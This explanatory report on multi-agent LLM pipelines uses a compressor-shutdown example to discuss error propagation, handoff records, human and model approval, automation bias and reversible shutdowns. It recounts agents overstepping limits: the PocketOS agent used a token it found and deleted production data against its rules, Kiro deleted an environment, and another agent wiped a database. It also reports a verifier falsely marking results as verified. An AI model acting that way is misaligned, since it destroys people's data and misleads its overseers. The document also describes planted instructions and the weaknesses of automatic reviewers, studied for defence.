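Giving later stages more evidence does not guarantee that they will use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs on question-answering tasks, and the other seven come from the collection behind MAST. For each run in Who&When, people have marked the agent responsible and the decisive mistake, which is the step that would have prevented the failure if corrected.

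In the Who&When runs, errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through, or around step 9 of a 50-step run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In ten runs, the error was a bad handoff at the start, when a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different version of the question.

In 68 of the 95 runs, or 72 per cent, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those 68, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

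Agents and tools flagged a problem in 29 runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the wrong information. An agent might change its next action but keep relying on the wrong information behind the problem. A compressor pipeline would fail in the same way if it requested another vibration reading but left "bearing failure" in the case notes as an established fact.

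Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one. The paper gives no figure for agreement between human annotators and Claude, but it compares Claude's starting point for each error with the human label in the 88 Who&When runs. The two matched in 40 runs and were within one step of each other in 52. Claude chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11. An earlier choice isn't necessarily wrong, because Claude was looking for where the error began and the human labels mark the decisive mistake.

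This comparison gives more support to the finding that errors enter early than to the finding that agents ignore evidence. The 72 and 88 per cent figures depend on Claude's judgement that something contradicted an error, and the comparison doesn't test that judgement. Every run in the sample failed, so the study can't show how often agents notice contradicting evidence and recover. It also doesn't cover anything like a shutdown, because almost none of the runs changed a shared or outside system.

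A text search of all the Who&When runs, done without relying on Claude's judgement, found 25 in which the model provider's content filter stopped the run and the surrounding program then printed a final answer no agent had produced. A shutdown pipeline with this flaw could send the supervisor a default diagnosis after the diagnosis model had crashed.

### When a later stage repairs or damages an answer

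Passing work to another model can also improve it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers on ten general topics through chains of two or three models. Unlike Singh and Pawar's agents, each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272. But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later models deleted or wrongly "corrected" some true claims.

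Access to the original question may have helped, but so may the order of the models. Each model's average scores match those for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3 always went third. LLaMA-3 might have made fewer unsupported claims in any position.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) directly counted repairs, which turned a wrong answer into a right one, and damage, which did the reverse. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered it after seeing the proposal, and a critic could then change the executor's answer. The repair and damage rates appear to be shares of all answers.

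| Model | Repaired as executor | Damaged as executor | Repaired as critic | Damaged as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |

Every model repaired more answers than it damaged, but the margin varied widely. As a critic, Claude Sonnet 4 damaged roughly two answers for every three it repaired. If it had received fewer wrong answers, it might have damaged more than it repaired. Its role also mattered, because it damaged very few answers as an executor. These are old models answering questions with fixed options, so the rates are weak evidence of how a current model would handle a compressor diagnosis.

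### A structured handoff record for the compressor

A structured record gives each piece of information its own field, so that a missing one is easy to notice. For the compressor, where loose mounts are four times as common as failing bearings, the record passed to the supervisor might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Problem it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Request key | One key, reused for every retry | The control system takes a retry for a new request |
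| Machine | Compressor 4, with the control system's own identifier | The pipeline stops the wrong machine |
| Reading | 4.2 millimetres per second, sensor V1, 10:02:15 | The next stage assumes the wrong unit or uses old data |
| Possible causes | Failing bearing 20%, loose mount 80% | A possibility becomes a certainty |
| Evidence | High readings from V1, which fit both causes; link to the raw data | Nobody can trace or check the claim |
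| Missing evidence | No reading yet from V2, on a separate mount | The supervisor assumes the investigation is complete |
| Proposed action | Stop compressor 4 | The action no longer matches the diagnosis |
| Required conditions | V2 also reads high; the reactor is between batches | The pipeline acts on an outdated check |
| Decision | Shift supervisor; approval expires at 10:12 | Nobody knows who decides, or an old approval remains valid |

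If the supervisor had to choose immediately between stopping and carrying on, a 20 per cent chance of a failing bearing would justify a shutdown, because it is above the 9.1 per cent threshold. But the supervisor can also see from the record that nobody has read V2. The earlier calculation showed that a reading from a second sensor would largely settle the question, so a quick check of V2 could save the batch. A supervisor who saw only the message "bearing failure, compressor 4" would have no reason to check. If the bearing might seize before anyone could read V2, the supervisor would need authority to waive the check.

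Requiring a source for each claim may be particularly useful. In the study of 95 failed runs, Claude judged that tracking the source of stored facts would have been the most direct remedy in 20 of them, more than any other control, though nobody reran the tasks to test this judgment.

Evidence is mixed on whether structure alone improves a handoff. In *Facts Without Rules*, DeepSeek-R1 preserved 83.4 per cent of hedges and other qualifying markers with a formal schema, compared with 78.1 per cent in free text, but GPT-5-mini preserved only 93.8 per cent with the schema, compared with 97.6 per cent in free text. A template with headed sections did better than either format, at 94.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 98.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini. The kind of structure therefore matters, and a schema with no suitable place for doubt could lead a model to omit it.

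Barrak reports much larger gains. A structured handoff raised accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons with a simple pipeline, lowered it in five and made no difference in two. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on programming questions rose from 61.4 to 97.6 per cent. But little of that gain can have come from the handoff, because Claude was already right about 96 per cent of the time as the planner, before handing anything over. It was right only 54 per cent of the time when it answered the questions alone, so a difference in the instructions or in how the program read the answers seems a likelier cause.

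Structured pipelines can also be slow. In Barrak's tests, they cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the median response time rose from about 2 seconds in light settings to 20–25 seconds in heavier ones. Most of the delay probably comes from calling three models, since filling in a form takes little time. A 25-second delay is acceptable if the bearing will last another hour, but not if it is about to seize.

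Ordinary software can check much of a structured record, which is the clearest advantage of using one. A program can reject a reading without a unit, an unknown machine, an expired approval or a request key that the control system has already used. It should require identifiers to match exactly, because "compressor 4" and "compressor 5" differ by only one character.

Checking whether the recommendation follows from the evidence is harder. One design in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) gives this job to a language model, which compares the handoff with the proposed decision. If the model objects, the system can try once to repair the decision. If the model objects again, the system abstains. This check could catch a recommendation to stop the compressor before anyone has read V2. It could not establish whether the 20 per cent estimate is right, because the checking model is given the same record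 as the supervisor.

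## Does approval catch the mistake?

A complete handoff record helps only if the person reading it refuses bad requests. Most of the language-model systems for cloud operations that Zhao and colleagues audited can only advise or investigate, so they depend on a person to do this. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests, and only 13.6 per cent refused it.

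### What an approver can check

An approver can check whether a request is well formed, authorised and right. "Stop compressor 4" is well formed if the machine exists and the command has every field the control system needs. It is authorised if the plant's rules allow this supervisor to stop this machine now. It is right if the compressor's bearing is failing and a shutdown would cost less than keeping the machine running.

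Software can check the form of a request and much of its authorisation against written rules. But authorisation can depend on earlier steps that the request doesn't mention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The rules permit both the tool and the recipient, yet sending the file breaks the user's instruction. At a plant, a supervisor may be allowed to stop either of two compressors, but stopping one while the other is off for maintenance would cut off the gas.

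Whether a shutdown is right depends on the bearing, and the pipeline's summary may read the same whatever condition the bearing is in. Suppose the supervisor sees only "bearing failure, compressor 4, recommend stop". The diagnosis model sends this message both for a failing bearing and for a loose mount that it has mistaken for one. A supervisor with no other information has to treat the two cases alike:

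P(approve | failing bearing, message) = P(approve | loose mount, message)

Approval then passes real and false cases at the same rate, so it doesn't change the odds that a shutdown responds to a real fault. A stricter supervisor who refuses half of these messages prevents half of the false shutdowns and half of the justified ones. To do better, the supervisor needs information that the message lacks, such as a reading from the second sensor or the knowledge that a technician refitted the mount yesterday.

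Coding agents often ask for approval with equally little information. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of permission decisions, points out that developers have to judge an operation's consequences and whether it fits the task they delegated. A prompt may show them neither. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 of 290 incident reports involved prompts that displayed a command without its effects. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

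Hossain and colleagues tested how much people's decisions improve when an approval screen shows more information. They divided 80 volunteers among four screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke the user's instructions. The two fullest screens contained the same facts, but one listed events in chronological order, while the other stated their combined consequence and linked it to the events that caused it. The ratio in the table is the factor by which approval would multiply the odds that a request is legitimate.

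| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.1 | 23 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 2.7 | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.5 | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from arranging them may be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Reviewers with the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one bad request a month.

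### Automation bias

Even people who have the evidence may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The standard definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A supervisor makes the first kind of error by approving a stop triggered by a loose mount, and the second by ignoring a grinding noise because no alarm has sounded.

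The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising a machine is hard. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then leave a person to watch the automation. People are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and operators who seldom run a process by hand lose the skill they need to judge it. If the machine makes the decision because it can weigh more data faster than a person can, the person can't check that decision in real time.

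*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice on 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Some of that drop may reflect the loss of helpful advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline.

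*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find it under similar conditions had much weaker evidence. A shift supervisor who knows the compressor and will have to explain the lost batch may therefore do better than most of these experiments suggest. But a plant in trouble combines high workload, complex tasks and time pressure, all of which make the bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*.

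Whether reviewers correct a mistake also depends on how much work it takes to disagree. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 online workers to eight versions of a task in which they checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Experts had established the correct figures, and some of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A reviewer can usually approve a shutdown with one click but may have to start an investigation to refuse it.

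### What a high approval rate proves

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests in one post and 97 per cent in another. These figures alone don't prove carelessness. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses nine of the dangerous requests and 21 harmless ones approves 97 per cent. So does a reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random, but that reviewer will catch fewer than one dangerous request on average.

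Other figures from Anthropic make routine clicking a more likely explanation. The same users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they do object when they are paying attention. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, though, because the user may just prefer another approach. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission checks switched off, and the approval rate doesn't cover commands that run without review.

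In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some type of action without a close look. When developers stepped in, they were mostly correcting a task the agent had misunderstood, not stopping a risky action.

Approving fewer individual steps can also mean that a user supervises differently. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, as summarised by jc-aiwiki, found that the use of full automatic approval rose from 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among the most experienced, while the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. Part of the shift towards automatic approval may reflect users changing the default settings to suit themselves, according to Anthropic's text as reproduced by The Greek Courier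 (2026). Watching and interrupting works for code that someone can restore, but with the compressor the supervisor has to intervene before the reactor has gone too long without gas.

The experiment with the planted command gives better evidence than any approval rate because the right answer was known. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. If they refused harmless commands at the ordinary 3 per cent rate, their approval multiplied the odds that a command was safe by only 1.12, which makes it about as useful as the lax supervisor's approval in the compressor example. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose database is at risk.

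### Models as approvers

A model can review every request. In the same experiment, Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and its performance stayed the same regardless of session length. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only six that they refused, but both allowed another 110.

These counts also show that the testers would have added little as a second check. They refused 15 per cent of the commands that the model blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. Some dangerous commands were apparently hard for both the model and the testers to recognise. Requiring approval from the model and a tester would have reduced the number of commands that got through from 116 to 110.

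The rate of false approvals varies greatly with the test:

| Test of Anthropic's automatic reviewer | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 generated attempts to steal data | 5.7% |
| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| 52 real actions beyond what a user had authorised | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous requests in an outside stress test | 81% |

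The false-refusal rate was 0.4 per cent on ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the outside test, which deliberately used unclear cases. Many risky changes also got through as file edits, which the reviewer doesn't examine. The other four results come from Anthropic, which sells the product. Its comparison of real sessions also favours the model. Among sessions already flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

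In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A model that approves shutdowns could similarly treat "keep the reactor safe" as permission to stop a compressor.

Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also hides the results of the agent's searches and commands, because an attacker may have planted text there. Giving the reviewer both made it worse at catching actions that went too far. But without them, the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If an agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a database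 or made it up.

A reviewer who sees no telemetry cannot judge whether the diagnosis behind a shutdown is right. It would be better to show the reviewer readings directly from separately mounted sensors and withhold the diagnosis model's argument. Hossain and colleagues' fullest screens similarly use a separate record of events and never rely on the agent's account of what it did.

A model used as a reviewer may also share blind spots with the stage it reviews. The reviewer that Anthropic described in March 2026 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and judged the actions of other Claude models. Models from different companies share many errors too, so using another company's model may not help much. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, although its experiment suggests that this helps only if people review more carefully than the testers did.

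### The Kiro disruption at Amazon

In December 2025, an AI agent caused or contributed to a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to explore their costs. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. A second person would normally have to approve such changes, but the engineers didn't require this. One senior employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

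Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the disruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. In a statement quoted by The Decoder (2026), AWS said that Kiro by default requests authorisation before any action. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

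The two sides also disagree about the earlier outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible if the earlier incident affected only internal systems. Fortune (2026) later reported that internal Amazon documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone had removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon replied that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it.

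Both explanations of the December disruption can be true. The agent had permissions that were too broad, and nobody else had to agree before it acted. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion whoever proposed it, while a second reviewer might have asked why the agent was deleting a working environment. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, though The Stack notes that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The incident is evidence that somebody could bypass the approval step, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer would have refused the deletion.

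### Can approval make a flawed system look acceptable?

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that a human approver can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He argues that requiring their approval therefore creates a false sense of security, helps to justify the use of flawed algorithms, and lets the agencies and companies behind an algorithm shift the blame to the person who approved its output.

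In the compressor example, the plant's managers might refuse to let an inaccurate diagnosis model stop machines by itself but accept it if a supervisor has to approve each stop. If the supervisor approves nearly everything, the plant can lose more money than it would without the pipeline, and the supervisor will appear in the log as the person responsible.

The opposing view is that such failures come from badly designed review, and that people do better with relevant evidence and a task they understand. Hossain and colleagues' results partly support this, since fuller screens cut unsafe approvals by more than half. So do the studies in which experts doing familiar work showed little or no automation bias. This evidence is compatible with Green's position, which is that an agency should show that the algorithm is suitable and the proposed oversight is effective before relying on either. The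 main disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof. Under Green's approach, a plant would have to test its supervisors' decisions before giving the pipeline any authority, whereas a more optimistic operator might start with a reasonable screen and improve it after mistakes.

Given how poorly people did in Anthropic's experiment, the operator should have to show that approval catches mistakes. A reviewer who catches few errors looks the same in the log as one who catches most of them.

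### Changes that may improve the review

Showing the approver the underlying evidence is the best-supported safeguard. An explanation from the model is a poor substitute. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Showing the raw readings before the recommendation could help a supervisor form an independent view, though the supervisor may not keep to it. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision in favour of a computer's wrong advice in 6 per cent of cases.

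The fall in refusals after 50 prompts suggests that fewer requests would help, but a short experiment found no such benefit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. A second group reviewed only the ten actions a model had flagged, including all seven, and blocked 53.9 per cent. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause fatigue, and some participants may have wanted the extra actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

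A third group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. They saw about 11 requests each but blocked only about 40 per cent of the unauthorised actions, mostly because they approved the others when asked. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended. Still, a plant whose only rule is "ask the supervisor" puts off the decision until there is least time to make it.

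More time to decide probably helps, since time pressure increases automation bias and reviewers with fuller screens took about twice as long as those with a short description. But neither finding shows that a compulsory wait would improve decisions, and a wait could cause a correct shutdown to be missed. Requiring a written reason is also unproven. *Bias in the Loop* suggests that more errors would get through if the supervisor had to give a reason only for refusing, because disagreeing would take more work. Any such requirement should apply equally to approvals.

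Test cases mixed in with real requests can measure whether the review works, even if they don't improve it. The plant could occasionally send the supervisor an old case known to involve a loose mount, with the stop command disconnected from the machine. Out of 30 such cases, the careful supervisor in the earlier calculation would approve about six, and the lax one about 27. The plant would also have to include past cases of real bearing failure, because otherwise a supervisor who refused every request would get a perfect score.

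## Why can a shutdown do harm, and when can it be undone?

Even the careful supervisor in the compressor example approves one in five false cases. The harm from each resulting shutdown depends on what relies on the machine and whether anyone can restore what the shutdown destroyed.

### Which machines are safe when stopped?

A circular saw is safe once it stops, because a still blade can't cut anyone and nothing else fails when the saw is off. A worker who suspects a fault should therefore stop it at once. But stopping a pump that cools a hot reactor is dangerous, because the reactor keeps producing heat. A hospital ventilator and the last generator supplying a town also have no safe stopped state.

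The compressor is somewhere in between, because the reactor depends on its gas. Engineers therefore have to define a safe state for the whole plant, such as "compressor stopped, reactor feed closed, batch held at low temperature". Reaching that state takes several commands in the right order. A pipeline that can only stop the compressor makes that machine safe but doesn't bring the rest of the plant to a safe state.

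Cloud servers are easier to stop, but only while the remaining servers have enough spare capacity to take over their work. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 700. If a faulty detector stops three of them, the other seven run at their limit. If it stops a fourth, the remaining six get about 117 requests a second each and start to fail. Their alarms are now correct, and a pipeline that stops every server with an alarm will stop them too. Power grids can collapse in a similar way when some generators disconnect to avoid damage and the rest have to carry more load.

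Stopping an AI agent can also do damage. If a monitor halts a coding agent while it is moving customer records between databases, some records may be in both and others in neither. The agent needs stopping points at which the data are consistent, and the monitor must be able to identify them.

### From pausing to deleting

Operators can often choose a milder action than a full stop. The table lists six actions, roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse.

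| Action | What it does | How to reverse it | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends work but keeps it in memory | Resume | Deadlines that passed in the meantime |
| Isolate | Cuts a machine off but leaves it running | Reconnect it | Requests that couldn't reach it |
| Restart | Stops a program and starts it afresh | Nothing restores the old memory | Unsaved work, and evidence of the fault |
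| Fail over | Moves the work to a standby | Move it back | Recent data the standby hadn't yet copied |
| Stop | Ends the work until someone restarts it | Start it again | Work in progress, such as the batch |
| Delete | Removes the machine or its data | Restore a separate copy | Everything since that copy |

Which action does the least harm can depend on the circumstances. Failing over to a standby with an exact copy of the data may lose less than a restart. A stop is easy to reverse only if the machine will start again, which in the cloud can depend on whether the provider has capacity for a replacement.

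The same command can also belong in different rows, depending on what it targets. Kubernetes, a platform for running cloud software, keeps a set number of copies of each program running. If an operator deletes one copy, Kubernetes replaces it, so the deletion works like a restart, but deleting the workload that manages the copies ends the service. Zhao and colleagues therefore require each action to target the right level of this hierarchy. They also note that customers who rent functions from a cloud provider generally can't restart a specific instance, so a procedure written for servers may have no equivalent for these functions.

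### How failover removed working servers at AWS

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage at AWS disrupted services in its Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. The automation involved was conventional, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes no role in the outage to an AI model.

The trouble began in the software that maintains addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. One program writes plans that list which load balancers should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, called Enactors, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one fails. An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

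That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan. The slow one then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, because its check was long out of date by then. The second Enactor's clean-up routine identified the old plan as outdated and deleted it, although it was now in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region at 11:48 pm Pacific time. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand, and they had restored all the addresses by 2:25 am.

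Other AWS systems depended on DynamoDB, including the one that launches virtual servers. Launches began to succeed again at about 5:30 am, but a backlog delayed the network settings that new servers need to communicate. The health checks for AWS's Network Load Balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, tested new servers before those settings arrived. AWS says some checks failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy.

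The automation took these machines out of service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. The repeated changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its results. The delays triggered automatic failover between availability zones (separate groups of data centres). The failover took more capacity out of service for load balancers that covered several zones. Customers got connection errors if the remaining healthy machines couldn't carry the load.

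AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am. At 9:36 am, engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought all the available healthy load-balancer nodes back into service and resolved the errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 pm. For those four and a half hours, false failovers couldn't occur, but the system also couldn't fail over automatically if a zone really broke down.

The health checks had correctly detected that some machines weren't responding properly, but the mistake was to treat a missing network connection as a sign of a broken machine. Each removal was easy to reverse, but together the removals caused an outage for some customers. The effects also spread to services where they were harder to reverse. Failed health checks led to the termination of servers behind Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, while AWS was struggling to launch replacements. People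 phoning call centres that used Amazon Connect heard busy tones or silence.

AWS doesn't say how many healthy machines were removed, so we can't tell from its account how much of the outage the failover caused. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover.

### How a correct decision can go wrong during execution

A pipeline can also do harm after a correct diagnosis and a sound approval, for example by acting on the wrong target. In April 2026, a customer of the hosting company Railway meant to delete an unneeded storage volume but deleted the one with the production data. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that the deletion command took effect immediately and permanently. Showing the target's recent activity before a deletion could expose this mistake, because an unneeded volume shouldn't be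 receiving new data.

A shutdown can also do harm if it stops partway. Suppose a safe stop requires the control system to close the reactor's feed, stop the compressor and vent the remaining gas. If the vent valve jams, the plant is neither running nor safely stopped, and the original plan doesn't cover what to do next. Reversing the shutdown may be dangerous too, because restarting the compressor would send gas towards a closed feed. Each step therefore needs its own check and an instruction for what to do if that step fails.

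A request key prevents the control system from carrying out the same stop twice, but repeated requests can still overload a system. During the AWS outage, the system that manages physical servers had to renew its contact with all of them at once. The attempts timed out before they finished, and the system queued them again. It made no progress until engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted some of its machines. AWS says it had no established recovery procedure for this situation.

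A successful reply is also weak evidence of recovery. "Stopped" may mean only that the controller accepted the command, and "running" may describe a server without a network connection. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reported that an agent asked to analyse a connection error deleted the database and its disk, then set up an empty database. Nobody has verified the report, but a new, empty database would accept connections and pass a simple health check. Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when the service meets its targets again and the queues of delayed work have returned to an acceptable level. An operator could also check that the data are still there.

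Restoring an agent from a saved state can also make it repeat an action. Suppose an agent saves its state at 10:00, orders a replacement bearing at 10:05 and crashes at 10:06. When the operator restores it, the agent has no record of the order and places another. If it creates a new request key for the second order, the supplier can't recognise the duplicate. The record of completed outside actions must therefore be kept where a restore won't overwrite it, and the agent must read it before resuming.

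### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, gave the first detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

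The agent found that some login credentials didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single deletion command. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds. The command deleted the production data and the backups stored with it. The newest backup he could recover was three months old.

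Nobody had approved the deletion, and both Cursor's standing instructions and the project's rules barred the agent from taking destructive actions unless asked. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation of its actions is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one is consistent with what happened.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

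According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had restored the recent data. He and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said this took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Crane says he sent Cooper a first public message within ten minutes of the deletion, but his company was without the data for more than a day, so the 30 minutes can't have begun with that message.

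Abdelwahab responded for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's command had also deleted entries linked to the volume, which made the backups look unavailable on screen. So the loss was reversible, apparently from the start, but the customer couldn't tell and had already begun to rebuild.

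Until then, a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested through the programming interface took effect at once and the customer could not undo it. Abdelwahab reports that Railway now keeps the data for 48 hours in both cases and also delays deleting the backups. Forty-eight hours would have been enough for Crane, who noticed within minutes. It might not be enough for a company that loses data late on a Friday afternoon and discovers the loss on Monday morning, more than 60 hours later.

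Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane, who had created the token to manage web addresses, says that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab lists several levels of access, including tokens for a single project or environment, and says this one had the broadest. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that some people on social media blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied that he hadn't given it access and that the agent had found the token. Whether an agent is given a credential or finds it matters little if the agent can search files, because it might use any credential it can read.

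### How STRATUS tries to make repairs reversible

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents that repairs cloud failures without human intervention and is designed never to leave the service worse than it was at the start. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read data. A mitigation agent can change the service, and an undo agent reverses changes that didn't work.

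STRATUS scores the severity μ of a state *s* as

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The three weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity.

The mitigation agent runs commands in short groups called transactions. It records the current state, runs the commands and scores the result. If the service hasn't crashed and the severity is no higher than before, the agent keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional non-regression.

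They prove it by induction. Let *b* be the severity when STRATUS first detects the failure. Suppose that severity is at or below *b* at some point between transactions. Reading data doesn't change severity, a transaction that the agent keeps can't raise it, and a transaction that the agent abandons returns it to its earlier value. Severity therefore stays at or below *b* after every step.

The guarantee covers only the states between transactions, which are the ones the other agents see. In one of the paper's examples, the mitigation agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. The other agents never see the 30, but customers who tried to use the service before the undo would have had a worse outage.

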